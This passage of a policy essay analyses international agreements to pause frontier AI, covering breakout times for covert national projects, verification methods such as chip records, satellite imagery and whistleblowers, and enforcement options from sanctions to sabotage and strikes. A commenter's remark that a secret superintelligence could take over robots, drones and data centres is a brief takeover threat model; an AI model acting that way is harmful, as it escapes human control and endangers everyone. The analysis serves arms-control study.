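- If the danger is high enough, they can keep pacing with any delay.

The longest tolerable delay rises sharply with the rate of disasters. This calculation uses the growth and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples and assumes that disasters arrive at a constant rate whenever a firm is ahead of safety. Pacing is impossible if that rate is below 0.5 per unit of time. As the rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the longest tolerable delay becomes about seven times as long. From 1.0 upwards there is no limit, because a firm that raced would lose more from the added risk than it gained, even if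 its rival never found out.

The models differ mainly in how dangerous it is to cheat alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety. One firm racing alone is as dangerous as two, so a firm that cheats faces the full risk of a race. In Gan's game, the risk is 20% if one country continues and 40% if both do. A country that cheats can therefore hope for a fairly safe breakout while its rival is afraid to respond.

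Neither assumption is clearly right. If the main danger is that somebody builds a system nobody can control, a single reckless project may be about as bad as two, and very high risk should discourage cheating. If a race is dangerous because each side neglects safety to stay ahead, a lone project could be more careful. In either case, a government is deterred by the risk it perceives, so one that underestimates the danger may cheat when a better-informed government would not.

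Fudenberg and Koh's firms also have an easier problem than two countries in a pause. Their top speed never increases, so a firm gains nothing by waiting to cheat, and the tolerable delay stays the same. Each firm always sees its rival's progress eventually, without spending anything to detect it, whereas a covert project might never be found. In the version with a delay, a new model creates no risk until the firm deploys it, which is also when its rival can see it. But a secret project to build superintelligence could be dangerous long before anyone outside knew it existed.

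## Detecting a secret AI project in time

Inspectors would have to establish that every state in an AI agreement uses its declared data centres only for permitted work and has no large undeclared ones. If they failed to establish either, a state could run a covert project.

### What inspectors have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, breaks these tasks into smaller ones. At a declared data centre, inspectors check that the operator trained its models as it reported, and that the models have the properties the agreement requires, such as a low enough score on a test of dangerous capabilities. They also check that the operator's reports account for everything the chips did. Elsewhere, they look for hidden data centres and large collections of chips spread over many places.

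Inspectors can prove that a state has a hidden data centre by finding it, but they can never fully prove that the state has none. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this asymmetry among the main challenges for AI agreements. Governments therefore have to decide what chance of finding a project in time is good enough, such as the 32% that deters cheating in Gan's example or the 90% that a more cautious government might want.

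Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. That scope fits Plan A, under which large training runs are legal and inspectors watch for ones that go too far. It fits the MIRI draft less well, because 1,000 H100s could reach that draft's training ceiling in 29 days. Their detection methods might miss a single run of that size, although a project that went on to match the leading models would need far more computing power.

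### Where the evidence comes from

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by the cooperation they require. A state can use some of them, such as intelligence gathering, on its own, so governments could start using these before agreeing on anything. Others require the inspected state's permission for inspectors to enter, or an agreement about the hardware itself.

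Nobody has measured how long any method takes to expose a real covert AI project. The middle column of the table is a judgement based on how each method works.

| Evidence | When it could reveal a violation | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | At the first stocktake after chips go missing | Companies keep the records, but governments would have to share and audit them |
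| Construction and power use | Possibly before the chips start running | In use now |
| On-site inspection | At the next visit | Could start at once where a state grants access |
| Devices that monitor chips | Within days or weeks, once installed | Pilot projects |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | At any time, or never | Programmes could start soon |
| National intelligence | At any time, or never | In use now |

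#### Chip records

Auditors can compare the number of chips a factory made with the number that arrived at declared data centres. This is fairly simple for new chips because so few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to trace. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of them are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

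Current chip records are much less complete than an agreement would need. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, a gap larger than most of the covert projects discussed below. Many of these chips are probably used for ordinary commercial work, and China could declare them if it joined an agreement. But the United States would have no reliable total to check the declaration against.

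#### Construction and power

Satellites can photograph a data centre while it is under construction, so the search for a secret project may start before any forbidden training begins. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with what companies and officials had said about them. The images did not always match the announcements, and the study concludes that analysts should not rely only on official timelines, permits and company publications.

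Both sites were public knowledge, so the study tests how well analysts can follow a known project, not whether they would find an unknown one. Satellite images also cannot show what the computers inside a building are doing, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger methods.

Power use is most helpful for detecting large projects. A project with 500,000 H100s would draw about 650 megawatts on average, by the method used earlier for Grok 4. A large power station produces about that much. If energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, chips five years newer would do the same work with about 120 megawatts. This is still a lot of electricity, but many legitimate factories use as much.

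#### Inspectors and monitoring devices

Physical inspections could begin immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. As an alternative, they consider an on-chip feature that reports the chip's location remotely, which would need fewer visits but more technical preparation.

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out. Security features in the chip could keep a record of its work for confidential analysis. Network devices that both sides had examined could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator declared. Or inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on computers they trust, and use power meters to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the data centre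 could have done.

The last of these methods needs very accurate accounts. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 10^26 FLOP in a month. A 1% error in the accounts would leave about 10^24 FLOP unaccounted for, which is equal to the MIRI draft's training ceiling. The same error would matter far less under an agreement with a much higher limit, such as Plan A.

Some security features are already common in chips, but Baker and colleagues warn that a state would have to trust the supplier, and that owners might need to replace insecure chips. Network devices and power sensors could be added to existing data centres. All three methods need much more research before inspectors could rely on them against a determined state. The blog Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic, and said in July 2026 that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one or two years to prepare.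 The blog's author knows the field but is not neutral, as he has recommended grants to organisations developing this technology.

The existing trials are far smaller than a large data centre. The engineering firm Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which reruns declared work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat Lucid's equipment and will publish its failures as well as its successes, which makes this a better test than a demonstration by the manufacturer.

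Cost looks like a smaller obstacle to monitoring than secrecy. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and say monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But the equipment has access to the same trade secrets and military work that make governments reluctant to accept inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose having computers analyse the data confidentially and report only whether the work complied.

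#### People

A covert project needs engineers, builders and officials, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes almost ready to use, since the programmes need no new technology. The researchers are less sure how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

A secret project is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each of them has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, a project known to 50 people has a 5% chance of exposure that year. With 500 people the chance is 39%, and with 2,000 it is 86%. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists employee leaks among the common reasons for doubting that a company could build superintelligence secretly, along with foreign spies, the project's need for electricity and its possible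 need for customers to help improve its models.

But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its first major defector came only after about fourteen years. On the same assumptions, someone would almost certainly have exposed it in the first year. People in a closed state do not decide independently, because they share the same fears and the same difficulty reaching anyone outside. A whistleblower programme would have to change those conditions, for example by giving staff regular private meetings with foreign inspectors.

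National intelligence services can look for a project without permission, and may find it through intercepted messages, computer networks or human sources. Their findings are harder to use in public, because a government may refuse to reveal its source and other members of the agreement may then not believe its claim.

#### Combining methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: chip security features, network devices, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They describe these as largely independent, so that one may work where another fails. Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of finding a covert project in time. If the layers are independent, all six have an 88% chance between them, and the three that depend on people, which are the only ones nearly ready, have a 66% chance.

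With Gan's payoffs, a 66% chance of detection would be more than enough to deter cheating, but about one covert project in three would still go undiscovered until too late. The 30% figure for each method is invented, and the assumption that the methods are independent is doubtful, because a state that controls its courts, borders and press may weaken interviews, whistleblowing and foreign intelligence together.

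### From evidence to a finding

A critic of AI Futures Project's plan argues that governments would have much more trouble agreeing on a finding about AI than on one about nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other has radar. In an AI dispute, governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree about what is dangerous. The critic concludes that leaders would worry about a rival acting on a false or invented finding, and might not sign the agreement.

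The comparison is fair for a dispute over whether a new training method is dangerous, but less fair for hidden chips. An agreement can define an undeclared cluster as a violation whatever it was computing, so inspectors who found one would not need to judge how capable its models were. Baker and colleagues also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. For instance, if a state had ten days to admit inspectors to a suspicious building and did not, the other states would know on the eleventh day that it had violated the agreement, even if they never saw inside.

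Independent evidence also reduces doubt. In the earlier example of false alarms, a single alarm was correct 32% of the time. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, the chance that the rival was cheating would rise to 81%, just above the 79% at which a government with Gan's payoffs should restart its own programme.

### Plan A's estimate of a covert project

In a supplement to Plan A, AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips to a secret project, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

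Other accounts of the plan measure the size of a secret project in different ways. Astral Codex Ten says investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. One of the plan's authors, replying to a question under AI Futures Project's announcement, says the scenario's covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The supplement's median was 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the same total, before allowing for the chance of detection.

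These figures are compatible if 1.5% is close to the most a cheat could hide and 0.25% is the amount hidden in one scenario. But they can't all be shares of the same country's chips. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% to both China's chips and the world's. If China owned a tenth of the world's compute, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding 14% of its own.

A reader asked why a covert project would need so long. By the reader's account, the leading developers are about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins in 2030, but the covert project gets there only around 2044. The author answered that compute drives progress and the project has very little of it. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so the covert project has one two-hundredth as much research compute as all the leading developers together.

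Gan's assumption that research goes twice as fast with four times the compute gives a rough check. With one two-hundredth of the compute, research would be about 14 times slower, so a year of work would take about 14 years. The table applies this rule to the other figures.

| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to do one year of the leaders' work |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the supplement's range | 200,000 | 22 years |
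| Project in the scenario | 500,000 | 14 years |
| Supplement's median | 1.5 million | 8 years |
| High end of the supplement's range | 2.8 million | 6 years |
| Astral Codex Ten's untraced 1.5% | 3 million | 6 years |

The match with 2044 may be partly luck, because AI Futures Project used a more detailed model. The rule also treats the leading developers as one team. If the best developer had only a quarter of the research compute, the project in the scenario would need seven years instead of 14. Even so, the table suggests that "more than a decade" fits a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents better than one with the full 1.5%.

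#### What the estimate assumes

The long breakout time depends on several conditions:

- The United States carries out the plan competently, and China does not start diverting chips much more than a year before the deal.
- The hidden stock stays about the same size, while the declared data centres keep growing.
- Few new algorithms reach the covert project.
- The project starts about a year of work away from superintelligence, not closer.

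The third condition is the most doubtful. Plan A requires developers to publish their research, so a covert project could read about every new method. Plan A tries to limit this by having permitted progress come mainly from more compute, which a covert project cannot copy. It also expects developers to invest less in new methods if they have to share them. But according to one commenter, one of the plan's authors has since agreed, on a podcast, that regulators rather than publication rules would have to do most of the slowing of algorithmic progress.

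Another commenter doubts that regulators could assess new AI methods before they spread. He imagines an American agency with 200 staff trying to judge a subtle improvement in an Indian company's model while also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and a data centre at sea that harms fish. In his scenario, companies in Europe and America copy the method before the agency reaches a view. He guesses that such a system could slow progress by at most half, and would prefer to limit chips and the machines that make them.

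Counting better methods as extra compute in the rule above shortens the breakout time from 14 years to a little over six if efficiency improves by 1.57x a year, and to four if it improves by 3x a year. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends about as much on controlling research as on finding chips.

Other omissions make the estimate too pessimistic. One commenter points out that AI chips may break after about five years of use, so a project that could not replace them might have few left long before 2044. The 14-year estimate also leaves out the chance that someone finds the project after it has hidden its chips. The same commenter puts the chance that espionage would uncover such a project at over 70%, although he was discussing a world with dismantled chip factories and very careful monitoring.

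Plan A expresses even more confidence that other governments would detect a covert project of this size, calling it very likely. It says that by 2040 they could be very confident that none existed, thanks to reliable lie detectors and better ways to monitor AI. Elsewhere in the thread, an author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two thirds if AI development pauses at the level of top human experts, and says that the case for Plan A does not depend on them. The case for ending the pause in 2040 without fear of a covert project seems to depend on them a little more than this suggests.

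A reader also quotes a verification target from the plan, "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified", and asks for similar figures for the plan's other security measures. Meeting this target could still leave 0.1% of the compute unverified. Out of 200 million H100-equivalents, that would be 200,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks.

#### How much a small hidden project matters

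The danger from a covert project depends partly on how much everyone else has agreed to limit their own AI development. One Plan A author argues that a project with 100,000 chips would gain little under the plan, because the permitted models would keep improving. Under a complete shutdown, it might gain a great deal, because other developers would make no progress. By 2040, it might have made its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

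The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip factories replied that a shutdown would give a covert project more time to get ahead but would make a secret superintelligence easier to contain. The superintelligence would have few robots, drones or data centres to take over, and building them would attract attention. Under Plan A, these would already exist in large numbers.

### Why Plan A's answer is years and Gan's is months

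Gan's follower can pass the paused leader within 12 months, while Plan A's covert project needs more than a decade. This is mainly because Gan's follower cheats with a whole national programme that keeps acquiring chips, while Plan A's covert project has only a small hidden share of chips.

Governments can assemble far more compute openly than they could hide. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a national American project could bring together about 27 million H100-equivalents, 54 times the stock of the covert project in Plan A. China would have less, but it could still cheat using chips it had not needed to hide.

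The two estimates also have different endpoints. Gan's 12 months end when the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped, while Plan A's decade or more ends at superintelligence. For a comparable goal, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, Gan's figure is about 48 months.

Most of the remaining difference comes from compute growth. Gan's follower starts with research ability equivalent to 1.7% of the leader's compute, which is not much better than Plan A's covert project, but its compute doubles every six months. If its compute stayed constant, Gan's equations would give about two decades instead of 48 months. The two models' estimates of how fast a small project of fixed size would work are therefore much closer than their headline figures suggest.

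The right estimate depends on whether verification works. If inspectors can see nearly all of a country's data centres, a country that cheats in secret can use only its hidden chips and probably needs years. If they can't, or if the country expels the inspectors and uses all its chips, Gan's estimate of months is the better guide.

### Three kinds of covert project

The next table combines breakout time with detection for three hypothetical projects. Each starts at a point where the leaders would need another year of work to reach superintelligence, and breakout time follows the same square-root rule as before. The last column assumes that the other parties need six months to respond and want a 90% chance of finding the project in time.

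| Project | Hidden H100-equivalents | Breakout time if methods stay the same | Breakout time if methods improve 3x a year | Inspectors must find it within an average of (3x case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state project | 500,000 | 14 years | 4 years | 18 months |
| Small state project | 10,000 | 100 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| Non-state group | 1,000 | 316 years | 9 years | 4 years |

The century-long figures mean only that the project would fail without better methods. The rule probably also underestimates how long the smaller projects would take, since a small cluster might be unable to complete the final training run at all. Most small states and groups would first have to reach the frontier or steal a model from someone who already has.

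If methods keep improving, a project with one fiftieth of the chips needs less than twice as long, because most of the progress in the later years comes from better methods, which the project gets without using its own resources. Inspectors therefore gain less time than they might expect by forcing a secret project to stay small.

They may also need that extra time. Suppose inspectors find large state projects after two years on average and small ones after seven. In the 3x case, they would catch about 82% of the large projects in time but only 62% of the small ones. Either chance of being caught would deter a government with Gan's payoffs, but both would be too low for a government that wanted a 90% chance of detection.

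The most useful evidence also depends on the type of project. A large state project needs so much power and so many chips that satellite images and sales records have a good chance of exposing it. To find a small one, which might draw 13 megawatts or less, inspectors would depend more on informants and intelligence. A non-state group's project is smaller still, but the group's own government will usually want to find it and can search buildings, question staff and demand records from chip sellers without another country's permission.

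## What the other parties can do after detection

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Ikle published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that a government planning to violate an agreement would consider what might happen after inspectors caught it. If it expected to be able to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response, even good inspection would not deter it.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, explains that Iklé distinguished restorative measures from punitive ones. Restorative measures bring back the military situation from before the agreement, while punitive ones leave the violator worse off than it was then. Iklé doubted that restorative measures would deter anyone, because the cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". To threaten punitive measures, the injured country has to be visibly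 willing to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race.

Gan's example, in which successful cheating gains a state 0.7, shows how much the choice of response matters. If k is what a cheater loses, compared with complying, when the response comes in time, then cheating does not pay as long as

p ≥ 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + k).

The table uses invented costs for the failed project and the sanctions.

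| What happens to a cheater that the others catch in time | k | p needed |
|---|---|---|
| It loses a cheap hidden project, and the agreement continues | 0.1 | 88% |
| It loses an expensive hidden project, and the agreement continues | 0.5 | 58% |
| The other side restarts, and both race | 1.5 | 32% |
| Both race, and the cheater also suffers sanctions worth 2.0 | 3.5 | 17% |

Destroying the project protects the honest state each time it works, but a cheater that loses little besides the project may try again. A race is a punishment in Gan's example only because both states much prefer the agreement to a race. A state that saw little difference between those outcomes would be in the position Ikle described.

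### From complaints to air strikes

Nobody has yet had to stop a forbidden AI project, so the delays in the next table are rough judgements.

| Response | Likely delay | Effect on the violator's gain | Why the violator might doubt the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic challenge | Days to weeks | None by itself | It can stall or deny |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Makes the project costlier | Other countries may not join in |
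| Chip embargo | Immediate for new chips, years for existing ones | Limits growth | Suppliers lose sales |
| Restarting one's own development | Months | Matches the gain without removing it | A race endangers both sides |
| Sabotage | Days to months, if prepared in advance | Delays the project | It can repair the damage or retaliate |
| Military strikes | Days to weeks | Destroys chips but not hidden copies of a model | Strikes could start a war |

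#### Diplomacy and sanctions

Under the MIRI draft, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too slow for AI. If the Executive Council then calls for an inspection, the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Under these deadlines, inspectors could enter about a week after the complaint.

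Because the council decides unanimously, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, left the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. The unanimity rule is probably easier for the two powers to accept, but much harder to use against them.

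The accusing government also has to persuade others. Roberts writes that many American allies came to distrust US evidence after the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that allies may find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to join in a punishment. They also care less about violations that do not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's. A secret superintelligence project should alarm everyone if MIRI is right about the danger, but governments that think MIRI is wrong might react just as mildly.

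Ikle expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also thought the injured country might drop them to protect other policies it cared about more. Sanctions have a mixed record. Roberts cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who credited them with helping to move North Korea's leaders during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after the country's first nuclear test in 2006, and North Korea kept building weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might worry about sanctions even less than North Korea did, because it could hope to be free of them within a few years.

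An embargo on chips targets the violation more directly. It would do little against a covert project that already had its chips, but it could badly slow a national programme that depended on new ones. By Gan's equations, cutting off new chips could extend a follower's work from four years to about 20.

Trying milder responses first takes time. Under the MIRI draft, except in emergencies, states are expected to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before resorting to force. If a government spent three months on each of these four steps in turn, they would take a year, which is as long as Gan's follower needs at the start of the pause to pass the leader.

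#### Restarting, sabotage and strikes

A state can restart its own development without anyone's permission, but doing so may take months and ends the agreement. Gan found that the threat to restart may also lack credibility early in a pause if a race would be very dangerous.

Sabotage can start sooner because a government can act on secret intelligence that would not convince a council. It also keeps the agreement in force, at least in public. The delay depends on how much work the sabotage ruins. If saboteurs spoil a fifth of a project's work, a breakout that would have taken 12 months takes 15. They would have to spoil half the work to double the time to 24 months.

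Past results suggest that it would be hard to delay AI training much through sabotage. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to destroy Iranian centrifuges. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on deterrence, says Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a training run of Grok 4's size would take about 18 days longer. Attackers could instead corrupt the training, but developers track a model's performance closely and can restore a copy saved before the damage.

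Air strikes can destroy far more hardware at once, but whether they end the project depends on what survives. After the bombing of Iran, its enriched uranium remained in deep tunnels. A model is easier to save than uranium because the violator can copy it to another site before the attack. Strikes are therefore most useful before the violator has finished training, when it still needs the chips most. Governments may not act that early. The United Nations began overseeing Iraq's disarmament in 1991, and Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years before the United States and Britain bombed it in response in 1998.

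### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes making sabotage the main restraint on AI, with or without a treaty. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

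Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect the rivals to disable the project before it finishes, and a state that anticipates this has little reason to start. They think the United States and China are already in this situation, because each could find and damage the other's large data centres.

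In their scheme, a state would begin with spying and then try covert sabotage, for example by using insiders to tamper with training data. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then attack them physically, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To limit escalation, governments would explain these steps to each other in advance and build large data centres far from cities. They would also allow inspections, so that states did not attack data centres that were only running consumer chatbots.

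The most unusual part of the proposal is that states would agree to leave their data centres vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences for a similar reason, since a well-defended country might be more willing to strike first.

#### When to act

Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. MIRI's essay objects that the start of a recursion is about as late as anyone could react. Developers also hand research over to AI gradually, so a rival may never see an obvious moment to act. The plan is also circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening to respond if the rival crosses it.

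In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney make a similar comparison with nuclear war, where each side can see the other's missiles coming and knows who launched them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that poor information about a rival's progress would make deterrence unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months or years between full automation of AI research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks and use mild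 sabotage as a warning when talks failed.

The comparison with the power grid is not very convincing, because everybody would notice a blackout, while a foreign government might not notice when a company's researchers stopped checking their AI systems' work. An arms-control agreement can deal with this better by banning something that happens earlier and is easier to see. MIRI's essay suggests limits on chip manufacturing or on large collections of chips. The earlier draft treaty goes further by treating any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said it was doing.

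#### Hardened and dispersed targets

A state could protect its AI project by putting it underground or dividing it among many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is impractical for the largest projects. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction.

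That estimate is for a rival to the world's largest data centres. A covert project under an agreement could be far smaller, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that cooling is much easier in smaller underground facilities. Their claim that AI projects are easy to attack is therefore weaker for the hidden projects that would remain under an agreement than for the huge, open ones it would already have stopped.

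Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could move its training to another site after an attack or rebuild what it lost. MIRI's essay describes exercises, which its author joined, in which players acted as the American and Chinese governments. The players often slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage, but no attack stopped one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if the project survives. A state under attack has to spend money and time on defences, and if it refuses all offers to negotiate, others will have better evidence of its intentions. A delay would help a government that was about to strike or restart its own programme, but otherwise it only postpones the breakout.

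#### Escalation

Sabotage can also start a larger conflict. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney point out. Chinese leaders might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and American leaders could face the same choice if China were ahead.

RAND researchers raised further doubts in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja report that the researchers worry governments would attack too early because of bad intelligence. The researchers also point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy the project, so it might as well keep going. Ikle objected to restorative measures for the same reason.

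Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence, and that rivals would consider attacking each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is a fair answer when everyone is racing and there is no agreement. But a mistaken attack could also destroy a pause that both sides were keeping.

Other researchers at RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. It could discourage cheating by reducing what a successful cheater gains. If cheating were worth 2.8 instead of 3.2 in Gan's example, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 32% to 17%. Resilience against a rival would be much less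 useful if the rival lost control of its own AI.

### Actors outside the agreement

A state that never joined the agreement has broken no promise, and a terrorist group may not care about sanctions, but the other parties would still have to stop them from building superintelligence.

#### A state that never joined

In an essay on countries that do not join the agreement, MIRI proposes ways to make staying outside unattractive. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer countries would get help with the costs. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members could refuse to import outsiders' AI services. MIRI argues that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so these measures should persuade most of them to join.

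The rules would also apply abroad. Members could not fund, teach or equip banned research in any country, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Former AI developers could get paid positions in safer fields, which would make it more expensive for an outside government to hire them.

These measures work best on a state that has few chips when the agreement starts. Its hardware would gradually wear out, although MIRI concedes that many years of research could produce methods efficient enough to make up for the shortage. If the state already had many chips, the coalition would soon have to consider sabotage or force.

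The draft allows any party to take such "protective actions" against members and outsiders, and justifies them as self-defence under the UN Charter. Members promise not to treat a measured protective action as aggression or retaliate for it, but an outsider and its allies would not have made that promise. The outsider might also reasonably object to other countries writing a treaty that allows them to bomb it.

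MIRI also warns that members might stop complying if they doubted they could halt an outside project in time. Failing to halt a project in one small country could therefore restart the race between the large ones.

#### A party that leaves openly

A party to the MIRI draft may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with a year under the Outer Space Treaty and 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 12 months, the departing state must give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the other parties may still take protective actions against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

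Scher and colleagues say these conditions go further than those they found in earlier treaties. They would work well for a government leaving for political reasons with no plans to race, but one that wanted to race would have little reason to hand over its chips. It might expel the inspectors on the day it gave notice and start training. By the earlier estimate, a country with 1% of the world's AI chips in January 2026 could have repeated Grok 4's training run about four times in a year.

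The requirement would still be useful because a refusal would be easy to see. The other parties could respond without first working out what the chips were doing, and could prepare their response in advance. But each would have to decide whether to treat the refusal as an emergency. If they waited for the 12 months to end, the notice period would help the departing state more than it helped them.

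#### A non-state group

A company that breaks the rules has money, staff and property to lose, so its own government can usually deter it with fines or prison. A group that wants to cause a catastrophe may not care what happens to it afterwards, but the authorities can still stop it by denying it the means.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking high-end chips, reporting suspicious shipments and adding features that reveal a chip's location. They also want developers to protect the weights of their most advanced models against theft. Theft matters most here because a non-state group would probably take longer than any other rogue actor to train its own model.

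The response to a private group could also be quicker than one to a state. Once the police find a suspicious building, they can get a warrant and seize the chips, perhaps within days and without any risk of war. The MIRI draft makes every party responsible for preventing banned work in its territory. If a government cannot enforce the ban, other parties could help it. If the government is protecting the group, they would have to treat this as a dispute with that government, which would take longer.

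### Enforcement against a nuclear power

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents for protective actions. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, the countries most able to build superintelligence, both have them. Either could also veto an inspection under the MIRI draft or sanctions in the UN Security Council.

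Whether a threat to strike either country is credible depends largely on how dangerous the enforcing government thinks AI is. For illustration, suppose it believes that finishing the project would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe, that a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project, and that nuclear war would be as bad as that catastrophe. It should then strike only if it thinks the strike has less than a 25% chance of causing a nuclear war. If it puts the risk from AI at 5%, that threshold falls to under 3%.

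MIRI thinks unaligned superintelligence would be worse than nuclear war, so a government that agreed with MIRI would accept a larger risk of war to prevent it. To be deterred, the violator would also have to believe that the government held this view. The violator probably doubts the danger, since it is building the system, and may suspect that others are exaggerating their fears.

Scher and colleagues try to reduce the risk of escalation by having members promise in advance not to retaliate. A state that was already breaking the agreement would have little reason to keep that promise after an attack on its territory. The other parties could still cut off the violator's chip supply, sabotage it quietly or restart their own programmes. These threats are more credible than the threat of an attack, but most of them take effect slowly, so an agreement between nuclear powers needs a longer breakout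 time than one that its members could enforce by bombing a data centre.

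## Ways to lengthen breakout time and to end an agreement safely

Governments can lengthen a cheat's breakout time by limiting its chips, the size of its training runs, or the methods and models it can copy. The MIRI draft and Plan A use many of the same tools but set them very differently.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | At most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Nearly all AI chips in licensed data centres that both countries audit |
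| New chips | Inspectors track them from the factory | The two countries jointly control who can buy them |
| Training | No runs above 10^24 FLOP; runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring | Companies may train up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Research | No research that advances toward superintelligence or weakens verification | Companies publish nearly all of it |
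| Length | Until someone can build superintelligence safely, potentially decades | A pause from about 2035 to 2040, or longer if necessary |
| If the agreement breaks down | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Each country can destroy the chips the other has added since the deal |

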